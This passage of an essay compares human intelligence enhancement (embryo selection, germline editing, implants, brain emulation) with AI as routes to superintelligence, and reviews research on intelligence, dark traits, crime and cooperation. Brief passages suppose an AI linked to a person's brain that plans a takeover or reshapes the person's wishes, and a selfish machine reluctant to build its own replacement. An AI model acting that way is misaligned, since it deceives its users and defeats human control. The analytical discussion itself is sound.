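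In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) report that polygenic scores can predict up to 11% of the differences in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. They estimate the influence of family background by comparing this result with how well the scores predict differences within families. If a score's effect among siblings were only three quarters (an invented figure) as large as among unrelated people, the gain from selecting the best of 10 embryos would fall from 5.7 points to 4.2.

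Some embryos also fail to develop after transfer. If each transfer had a 50% chance of leading to a birth, parents would often end up with their second or third choice. This and the weaker prediction among siblings would together cut the gain to about 3 points. It would fall to about 2 if the parents gave equal weight to an unrelated trait, such as a lower risk of heart disease. Many patients also have fewer than 10 embryos. According to Mother Jones (2026), a 2019 article in the journal *Cell* put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 points.

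The fertility company Nucleus Genomics now advertises larger differences. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the company presented in September 2026. The model uses about 7 million genetic variants and predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 10 embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would gain only half of that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings and reported that it explained about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability. The table gives almost the same gain for a score that explains that much, so the company's arithmetic is sound if the 19% is right. But nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of children chosen in this way.

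### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Embryo selection could become much more powerful if scientists could repeat it without waiting for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, they would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, fertilise those eggs and select again. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with more than two centuries for ten generations of ordinary reproduction.

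With today's 12% score and 10 embryos per round, gaining 50 points would take about nine rounds. With the much better score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, it would take about five. Both figures are optimistic, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that later rounds depend on. Repeatedly mixing the DNA would also separate some of the markers in the score from the variants that affect intelligence.

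tsvibt reaches 50 points by a similar calculation. He supposes that scientists could raise an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations, through repeated selection or another method. He takes the correlation between the score and IQ to be about one third, so IQ would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Choosing the best of 10 embryos once raises the score by only about 1.1 standard deviations. An average couple's child would then have an expected IQ of about 150, far short of tsvibt's target of 7 standard deviations above average. To reach that target with the same amount of selection, the score would have to explain about half of all differences in IQ.

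The missing step is turning a cell that has the chosen genes into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right marks to develop normally. tsvibt calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck. He thinks that if scientists solved it, repeated selection might cost roughly $100,000 per genome and take a few months. In spring 2026, Mother Jones still described lab-made human eggs as something for future clinics.

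Many people might also refuse the procedure. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. But approval of fertility treatment was similarly low before the first test-tube baby was born in 1978, and it rose sharply afterwards. These surveys are therefore weak evidence of what parents would do once healthy children had been born through the procedure.

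### Editing embryos

Germline editing changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that is inherited. It could add favourable variants that neither parent has, whereas embryo selection can only choose among the combinations that the parents produce. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents' average, while 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50 points.

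Only a few edited children are known. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. *How to Make Superbabies* describes all three as healthy six years later, but Mother Jones notes that nobody has independently confirmed the twins are immune. The experiment aimed to disable one gene, which is much simpler than changing a trait that depends on thousands of genes.

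Laboratory methods have since become more precise. Base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes it less likely to damage chromosomes. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using it in single-cell human embryos at two sites, one affecting cholesterol and the other a form of haemoglobin (Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). Particle.news' *Columbia Team Reports First Precise Base Edits in Human Embryos* notes that many embryos had both edited and unedited cells, and that high doses of the editor harmed them. In another 2026 experiment, scientists used base editing to show that human embryos need the gene NANOG to form the future body (Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development*). Both were laboratory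 research, and neither tried to affect intelligence.

Editing an embryo directly probably allows about five changes, according to *How to Make Superbabies*. The gene-editing molecules have about a day to work before the cells start dividing, and too many of these molecules would kill the cell. If the average edit adds a tenth of an IQ point, five would add half a point, or somewhat more if scientists chose the variants with the largest effects.

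Making hundreds of edits would require a different procedure. Scientists would edit stem cells, grow copies, check their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat the process before making an embryo. Checking would be essential because even if each edit had a 99% chance of succeeding without damage, a cell that received 500 would have less than a 1% chance of having no failed edits or damage. At 99.9% per edit, the chance would be about 61%. A 2023 paper by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues offered a possible way to keep stem cells able to form a whole organism, but nobody has shown that edited human stem cells can become healthy children.

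Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A polygenic score can include a variant that has no effect itself because people usually inherit it together with one that does. This matters little when parents choose between whole embryos, but editing the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Geneticists can identify the important variants more accurately by studying more people, and *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that testing the IQ of more people in existing genetic databases would more than double the expected gain.

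### Editing adults and connecting brains to machines

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait. Doctors have edited genes inside patients' bodies since 2017, and in 2025 an American baby, KJ Muldoon, received a treatment designed for his own genetic disease. But that treatment changed one gene in the liver, whereas raising an adult's intelligence would require many changes in a large share of the brain's cells.

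tsvibt thinks adult editing might at best add 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. That would count as strong enhancement, but he calls it an optimistic ceiling. Editors are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA. Many of the genes that affect intelligence do their work during childhood, and an edit at 30 cannot repeat a childhood. No one has yet raised a person's intelligence in this way.

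Brain implants have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, helped paralysed people communicate and let patients control robot arms, but engineers don't know what signals would improve a healthy person's reasoning. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would produce superintelligence: surgery is risky, the eyes and ears already carry information into the brain very well, and the brain is probably slow for other reasons.

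tsvibt sees more promise in linking parts of the brain to one another, or one person's brain to another's, because neurons already know how to use signals from other neurons. He estimates that a major improvement would take more than a million connections within one brain, while the implants of 2024 provided fewer than 10,000 and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. Linking two people might require only about a hundredth as many connections. It might also give them little beyond a faster way to talk.

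### Predicting minds beyond the human range

tsvibt's 50-point estimate assumes that the relationship between score and IQ would remain a straight line much further up than anyone has observed. An IQ of 150 is not extraordinary, but a score 10 standard deviations above average is. Going by the bell curve, fewer than 1 person in 10<sup>22</sup> would have one.

The relationship could also weaken if variants act differently in combination than alone. A commenter on *SRG 4* pointed out, however, that adding up separate effects already accounts for most of the inherited differences in such traits. This is good evidence about ordinary people, but it doesn't rule out interactions that matter only in someone who has nearly all the favourable variants.

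Evolution gives another reason for caution, which tsvibt calls Algernon's law. If a simple change would have made people more intelligent without reducing their survival or number of children, evolution would probably have made it already. Any easy improvement should therefore have a hidden drawback. But some drawbacks that mattered to early humans no longer do, such as the extra food needed for a brain that uses more energy. Evolution also had no way to gather hundreds of scattered variants in one embryo, as scientists could.

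Animal breeding shows how far inherited traits can change. *How to Make Superbabies* notes that modern meat chickens weigh about 40 standard deviations more than their wild ancestors, mostly because breeders combined variants that already existed. The chickens are not especially healthy, but their breeders cared about health only where it affected productivity. Breeders could also test each generation before breeding the next, whereas strong enhancement in humans would first be tested on the children themselves. The post therefore recommends staying near the limits of natural human variation at first.

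Some evidence suggests that small gains would not have serious side effects. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight, an embryo-testing company, found that variants which lower the risk of one disease but raise the risk of another are rare. Herasight profits from that conclusion, but *How to Make Superbabies* reports a similar pattern. Neither result covers people far outside the normal range, and checking only for diseases would probably miss changes in ambition or empathy, which matter more for the risk of catastrophe.

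### Companies and funders

The companies that already have products offer embryo selection. Nucleus launched its service in June 2025 for $5,999 (Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*). By December 2026 it claimed to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including intelligence (CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, led an early $3.5 million funding round for Nucleus. Heliospect had been quietly offering similar predictions since about 2023, with an expected gain of 3 to 7 IQ points.

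Herasight also offers IQ predictions. Its communications director told *Mother Jones* that an embryo's score on its own was "borderline nonsense" and that parents should first look at serious health risks. Another company, Orchid, tests for intellectual disabilities but says it does not predict IQ. Some parents have paid up to $50,000 for such tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*. The newspaper put the gain at perhaps 3 or 4 IQ points.

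In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that selecting for intelligence was outside the field's scope. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) notes that scientists are also divided.

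The companies that want to edit embryos are at a much earlier stage. Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his husband. Cathy Tie launched Manhattan Genomics the same year and by September 2026 was running Origin Genomics, which was testing gene repair in cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Tie and Preventive say they want only to prevent disease. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that this limit will last, because federal money cannot pay for embryo editing research, so private investors decide its direction.

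Bootstrap Bio was more open about wanting to modify intelligence, and it closed for lack of funding. tsvibt's Berkeley Genomics Project, founded in late 2024, argues publicly for embryo editing. Funding has gone mainly to selecting embryos and preventing disease, although an editing method safe enough for preventing disease could later be used for other purposes. Armstrong has described a future clinic that would combine lab-made eggs, embryo selection, editing and artificial wombs.

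### The calendar

Suppose a strong method became safe enough to use in 2030, which would require several of the missing steps to succeed within four years. A child conceived that year would turn 20 in about 2050 and might finish scientific training a few years later. If regulators waited to see how the first children were doing at age 10 before allowing wide use, most enhanced people would not reach 20 until after 2060.

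AI is improving much faster. METR found in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours. If the trend continued, growing about tenfold a year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027 and more than a year of full-time work by late 2028. The trend may not last, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. It is easier to train models for such tasks than for judgement.

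Forecasts now put the arrival of ASI sooner than they used to. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that it will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A child conceived in December 2026 would be about three months old at the start of 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

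tsvibt disagrees. Mother Jones reported in spring 2026 that he put the odds of a general AI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%. Since he expects ASI to be lethal unless someone solves alignment, he presumably thinks it more likely than not that ASI won't arrive by then. His estimate predates METR's latest results, but the other forecasts are unstable too. Before their November update, even the AI Futures forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

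If the shorter forecasts for ASI are right, only methods that work on adults could make a difference before it arrives, and nobody has shown that any of them raises intelligence by more than a few IQ points. AI might help scientists develop embryo methods sooner, but the children would still need just as long to grow up.

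## Whether people could improve themselves as fast as machines might

A twenty-year childhood is an even bigger obstacle if each generation of enhanced people has to grow up before it can design the next. But if people could set off an intelligence explosion, as machines might, a project that started with a few gifted children could lead to superintelligence.

### Good's argument with people in place of machines

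Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good expected one by 2000.

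In the 2014 reading group *SRG 4*, a participant rewrote the passage with a person in place of the machine. In this version, an ultraintelligent person would far surpass everyone else at every intellectual activity, including improving people, and so could produce even better people, leaving ordinary people far behind. The participant asked whether this argument worked, and one reply was that it worked as well as the original.

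The logic is the same, but the human version needs several premises that are harder to defend:

1. A person could be far more intelligent than anyone now alive.
2. Such a person would be much better at improving people.
3. The improvements would stay large from one generation to the next.
4. Each generation would want to produce a better one.
5. Each round would be quick enough for the process to count as an explosion.

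One participant objected that even someone 3 standard deviations above John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because nobody has the time to learn it all. This barely weakens the argument, which only requires exceptional ability at improving people. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion needs just one ability that helps those who have it create more of it. Other abilities rise only as far as they are connected to that one. Each generation might therefore be better at genetics than the last without being any better at politics or war.

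It is less clear that improving people mainly requires intelligence. Another participant imagined a wasp that surpassed all other wasps in every mental activity but still could not build a simple computer. Enhanced geneticists would need DNA and test scores from millions of people, and parents willing to try the result. They would also have to wait for the children to grow up to learn how well a design had worked. AI researchers need chips and electricity, but they can test many ideas within days on computers they already have.

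Chalmers thinks the most promising way to resist the machine argument is to deny that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent minds. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. Gains could shrink this way for machines too, but there is more reason to expect it for people, because their neurons are slow and their brains have to fit inside a skull. People would probably reach these physical limits before they ran out of favourable genes. In the earlier model of 10,000 variants, someone with every favourable version would be 100 standard deviations above average, though that is far outside the range where the model can be trusted.

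People and machines would also have different motives for enhancement. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Adult humans cannot improve themselves in this way, and embryo enhancement improves someone else, so a person who wanted power would gain nothing from it for twenty years and might then face more capable rivals. Most parents do want their children to surpass them, which could keep the process going, but each round would take a generation.

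### Speed, copying and self-modification

The last premise, about speed, is where people and software differ most:

| Property | Biological person | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Neurons set the limit, and enhancement would change it little | Faster chips can raise it |
| Copying | Nobody can copy an adult mind, and even a clone starts as a baby | Takes minutes if enough computers are free |
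| Time from design to working mind | 20 to 25 years | Weeks or months of training |
| Self-modification | Hard to aim and often impossible to undo | A system can try a change on a copy and delete the copy if it fails |
| Physical size | The skull limits it | The supply of chips, electricity and money limits it |
| Sharing a learned skill | Each pupil needs months or years of teaching | Every new copy already has it |

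The difference in speed of thought is easy to exaggerate. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good says that a computer's pulses are probably about a million times faster than the brain's. A mind that thought a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. But Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine to need an enormous number of parts working at once. Those parts have to wait for one another's results, so the speed of a single part is a poor guide to the speed of the whole mind.

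Copying and sharing are clearer advantages for machines. Bostrom doubted that anyone could download a skill from one brain into another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way, as *SRG 4* explains. People have found partial substitutes, such as writing, printing and the internet, each of which helped them invent the next. This may be the best real example of humans improving their own thinking, but it took thousands of years.

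### Three generations compared

Suppose that enhanced people start designing their successors as soon as they reach working age, that an AI system takes three months to design and train a better one, and that copying a finished system takes ten minutes. Both figures are invented.

| Generation starts work | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| First | After 20 to 25 years | After 3 months |
| Second | After 40 to 50 years | After 6 months |
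| Third | After 60 to 75 years | After 9 months |

Producing a thousand enhanced people would also require a thousand pregnancies and childhoods. If copying software took ten minutes and every copy could be copied in turn, one system would become 1,024 in 100 minutes, given enough computers. Software would still be ahead if each round of improvement took five years, because its third generation would be in use after 15 years, when the first enhanced people were still at school.

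Rounds of software improvement might also get shorter. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who doubled computing speed every two years of their own time. The first doubling would take two years, but the researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. Each human generation would still take 25 years, because the children of more intelligent parents would take just as long to grow up.

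Repeated embryo selection could fit many genetic generations into a few years, but the scientists doing the selecting would not be enhanced themselves. Their methods might improve every year, as other technologies do, without help from the enhanced children. Only a method that worked on adults would let people quickly improve their own minds and then use them to improve the method. With adult gene editing, that process would stop soon after it began, because tsvibt's optimistic limit on the gain is 30 to 45 points.

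Enhanced people who wanted greater intelligence could also build better machines, which would be quicker than having more intelligent children. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". Good's argument may therefore apply to people in one sense, since they could start a process that machines would finish.

### Emulated people

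Whole brain emulation would remove most of these biological limits. In Bostrom's outline, as given in The Conversation, technicians would freeze or otherwise preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and a large computer would run this map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt writes that engineers could read every part of the emulated mind, run several copies of it and compare the effects of different changes.

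*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which may produce the same behaviour by different means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

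Chalmers notes that beyond some point, emulating a brain more accurately produces a closer copy but not a more intelligent mind. An intelligence explosion would therefore require someone to modify the emulation, and *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, warns that people would understand modified emulations less well than ordinary ones. It adds that emulations might build AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. The second might be easier, because the minds overseeing it would already be fast and numerous.

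Bostrom also doubted that a faithful copy of a person would come first. Long before researchers could make one, they might learn enough about the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Later but still imperfect attempts might produce the distorted, roughly human mind he described. In both cases, reproducing useful abilities would take less accuracy than reproducing a person's character.

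The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives biological reasons to expect this. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Those slower changes seem easy to disturb. Antidepressants alter emotional responses, for example, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme affects thinking style. By contrast, people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore sound sensible at first and gradually become a different person.

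This supports tsvibt's warning that emulation is the method most likely to change a person's values. Engineers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this would make the problem worse. Training can easily find a substitute that performs as well as the missing part but may work differently. The result might behave just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge. According to the essay, a true emulation would be worth its risks because it might stop a misaligned ASI, but researchers would have many partial successes first, and AI companies could use each of them. One commenter mostly agreed but thought that mapping the wiring of whole brains would still do more good than harm.

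### The state of emulation research

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have completed several wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to pick out single signals. A wiring diagram isn't enough without such data. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate its brain activity, as Davy Deng explains in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

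In March 2026, Eon Systems demonstrated a software copy of a fruit fly's brain that controls a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how the copy's 139,255 neurons make the simulated fly walk, turn and groom its antennae. The fly cannot form memories, because the software leaves out the changes that let a brain learn. It therefore cannot work out how to improve itself, an ability that Good's argument requires. Eon aims to copy mouse and human brains next, according to *The Mousing Problem* (2026), but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

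A Stanford University project also aims to build a digital model of the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the data will come from brain scans of people watching, listening and remembering. Such scans cannot distinguish individual neurons, so even a very good model would be a simulation rather than an emulation of anyone's brain.

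The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, suggests the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even a superintelligent AI would probably need about a year to emulate a person, because lab-grown neurons take months to mature and someone has to slice and scan real tissue. If current AI forecasts are roughly right, emulation will come too late to be the first route to superintelligence.

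Emulations might also be slow and expensive. The memo estimates that one would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour and think at most five times faster than a person. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations, while the same chips could run thousands of copies of an AI model. These are rough estimates made with the help of an AI system, and better methods could greatly reduce the cost. But if the estimates are even roughly right, no one could quickly make millions of copies of an emulated scientist.

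### People connected to AI

Brain implants that link a person to an AI system raise the question of whose intelligence is growing. Chalmers counts people whose thinking relies on non-biological parts as artificial, so by his definition a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be a superhuman AI. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one participant argued that a team of humans and ever better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence and might keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said that the AI's abilities would achieve nothing without human initiative.

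One way to locate the danger of an implant that connects a person to an AI is to ask what would happen if someone cut the connection. If the AI could still plan and carry out a takeover, the implant made little difference and the problem is a misaligned AI. If the AI only did what the person wanted, the problem is a human with a powerful tool, and that person could probably do nearly as much harm by using the AI through a keyboard. The connection itself would be dangerous if the AI could use it to change what the person wanted. The person might mistake the AI's suggestions for their own ideas, and friends and colleagues who had known them for years might keep trusting them.

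Current brain implants carry far too little information for thoughts to merge in this way. A commenter in *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* guessed that the link between the brain's two halves carries about 100,000 times as much.

Even with better implants, the human would be the slowest part of a human-AI pair. If a person had to do 10% of the thinking and the AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the pair could work at most ten times faster than the person alone. People competing with other such pairs would be tempted to leave more decisions to the AI. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers writes that people who wanted to match non-biological systems would probably have to give up their biological core, either by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it. They could then copy and redesign themselves as software can, and the limits that prevent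 a human intelligence explosion would no longer protect others from them.

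## Whether more intelligent people behave better or worse

Enhanced people who keep their biological brains could not copy or redesign themselves the way software can, so the danger they pose depends heavily on how each of them behaves. Studies suggest that more intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes and are better at sustaining cooperation, but are about as manipulative and self-important as everyone else.

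Intelligence might reduce the wish to harm others, leave that wish unchanged but make people better at acting on it, or help them hide the harm they do. The evidence is hard to interpret because intelligence could improve concealment whether or not it reduced the wish to harm. If intelligent people have few criminal convictions, for example, this could mean that few of them want to hurt anyone or that the police catch few of those who hurt someone.

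### Dark traits

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found no evidence that intelligence is linked to psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. It combined 48 samples with 10,313 people in total. The correlations between intelligence and the three traits all fell between −0.05 and 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Such research does not support the earlier view of Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, that the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*).

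O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) included them and drew on 143 studies. Intelligence correlated at −0.075 with psychopathy among 34,253 people, and at about 0.02 with Machiavellianism and narcissism among far fewer people. An earlier meta-analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), also found a small negative link with psychopathy.

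Only some components of psychopathy are less common among intelligent people. Michels found that higher intelligence went with less impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and lawbreaking, but was unrelated to superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulation. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are probably those who are cruel, manipulative and free of guilt but not impulsive. Enhancement might therefore produce fewer reckless criminals without making people of this kind less common.

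The evidence is less consistent than these averages suggest. Michels combined the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people with an average IQ of 93, and found a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy. Most of the studies had individually found a correlation of only about −0.1, perhaps because each included too narrow a range of people. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* mentions a newer meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that did link Machiavellianism with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

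Neither O'Boyle and colleagues nor Michels covered sadism, the trait that matters most to people who fear a cruel ruler. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online psychology tools, found a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism among 701 people. This is encouraging, but it is one sample, and the same sample showed a correlation of −0.20 between IQ and narcissism that the much larger meta-analyses did not find.

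### Kindness

Studies of ordinary personality also suggest that intelligence has little to do with how pleasant people are. Freethink's *An enormous study links intelligence and personality in surprising ways*, which describes Stanek and Ones's work, reports that agreeableness has the weakest link with intelligence of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure. But agreeableness includes both compassion, which goes with higher intelligence, and politeness, which goes with lower scores on some mental abilities. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports that more intelligent people also tend to value benevolence more, although the links were weak and may not be causal.

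These studies are the most direct test of whether intelligence reduces the wish to harm, and they suggest it does so only slightly, if at all. But most rely on questionnaires, and if clever, callous people lie on them more successfully than other callous people, the results make intelligence look more benign than it is.

### Violent crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, compared the military test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their violent convictions up to 2009. Court records of this kind don't depend on people's honesty about their own character. Among the brothers in the study, those with a violent conviction had scored about 10 IQ points lower on average than those without one.

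Clever men might commit fewer crimes because they come from calmer or richer families. To check this, the researchers compared brothers. About 6.6% of the full brothers had a violent conviction. In the researchers' statistical model, scoring 15 points higher on the intelligence test goes with a drop in risk from 6.6% to about 3.0%. When they compared full brothers with each other, the drop was only to about 4.4%. Errors in the test explain some of the difference between the two estimates, but probably not all of it. Family background therefore seems to account for part of the link between intelligence and crime, and the rest may be causal.

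Convictions count only the offenders whom the police catch, so the Swedish result could partly reflect more intelligent offenders being better at hiding their crimes. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* raises this possibility after finding that young people with higher IQs had fewer new arrests for serious crimes. But *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* notes that delinquents also have lower IQs in studies that ask people about their own offences, so concealment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On average, delinquents score about half a standard deviation below other people.

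There is less evidence on whether intelligence makes malicious people more effective. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, intelligence slightly changed the link between manipulative traits and aggression, but the statistical model explained only 2.9% of the differences in aggression. Psychopaths also seem to be worse than average at understanding what other people feel. *Cold hearts and dark minds* reports a correlation of −0.23 between psychopathy and this ability, which suggests that the typical psychopath is not a gifted manipulator. These studies don't show what an exceptionally able psychopath could do, and street violence is a poor guide to crimes that require years of planning.

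### Cooperation games

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested 792 people in several games played for money, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both refused. If only one cooperated, that player got 12 and the other got 50. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

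In a repeated game, groups with high and low intelligence scores started with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, people in the high-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and those in the low-scoring groups about 40%. Cheating a cooperative partner gained a player 2 points at once, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player earned 23 fewer points in each later round. With three more rounds on average, that came to 69 points.

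The high scorers were not noticeably kinder. Both groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice, and high scorers were at least as quick to punish partners who cheated. The low scorers more often broke off cooperation that was working, which the researchers interpret as failing to carry out their own strategy. In games without a short-term temptation to cheat, the two groups did about equally well. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, both groups usually cooperated little.

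The experiment therefore suggests that intelligence makes people better at pursuing shared long-term interests. That would help a society of enhanced people keep agreements, but it would help conspirators just as much. The experiment gives no reason to expect more intelligent people to behave well towards those whose cooperation has little value to them.

Two later experiments mixed people with different intelligence test scores. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found that low scorers cooperated more and earned more in mixed groups than among themselves. High scorers earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, and were less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had cheated. These results may not apply to enhancement, because the players did not know one another's scores, whereas everyone might know who was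 enhanced.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told some players roughly how their partner had scored on an intelligence test. Among 100 people playing the prisoner's dilemma, this made the higher scorer less likely to start by cooperating. The odds fell by almost 80% and the probability by about 12.5 percentage points, with a larger fall when the gap in scores was wider. The lower scorers earned less as a result, while the higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly.

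In another game, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Higher scorers who knew they had the advantage pushed harder for the outcome they preferred, but did not get it more often. When the researchers made the less favourable outcome much worse, this effect disappeared, perhaps because lower scorers were less willing to give in.

The participants were students playing for about 12 euros each, and the gaps in ability between them were far smaller than those strong enhancement would create. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about a society divided by ability. The higher scorers may not have wanted to harm anyone and may simply have doubted that their partners would understand the game, but the lower scorers still lost money.

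### The effects of power

Dukakis and Dai pointed out that a person may also have behaved well because other people could stop them from behaving badly. The most famous test of this is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to play guards or prisoners. Some guards became so abusive that he ended the study after six days. But recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be harsh, so the experiment provides at least as much evidence about obedience as about the effects of power.

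Some findings from experiments that only make people feel powerful have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, among 42 people, those who held expansive postures differed from those who held closed ones in their hormone levels and willingness to take risks. A 2015 replication with 200 people found neither effect, although those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful.

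Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. Althaus and Baumann cite one by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in which leaders could pay themselves more by reducing the total for their group. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more often. People who had tested as honest did it less at first, but power eventually had the same effect on them.

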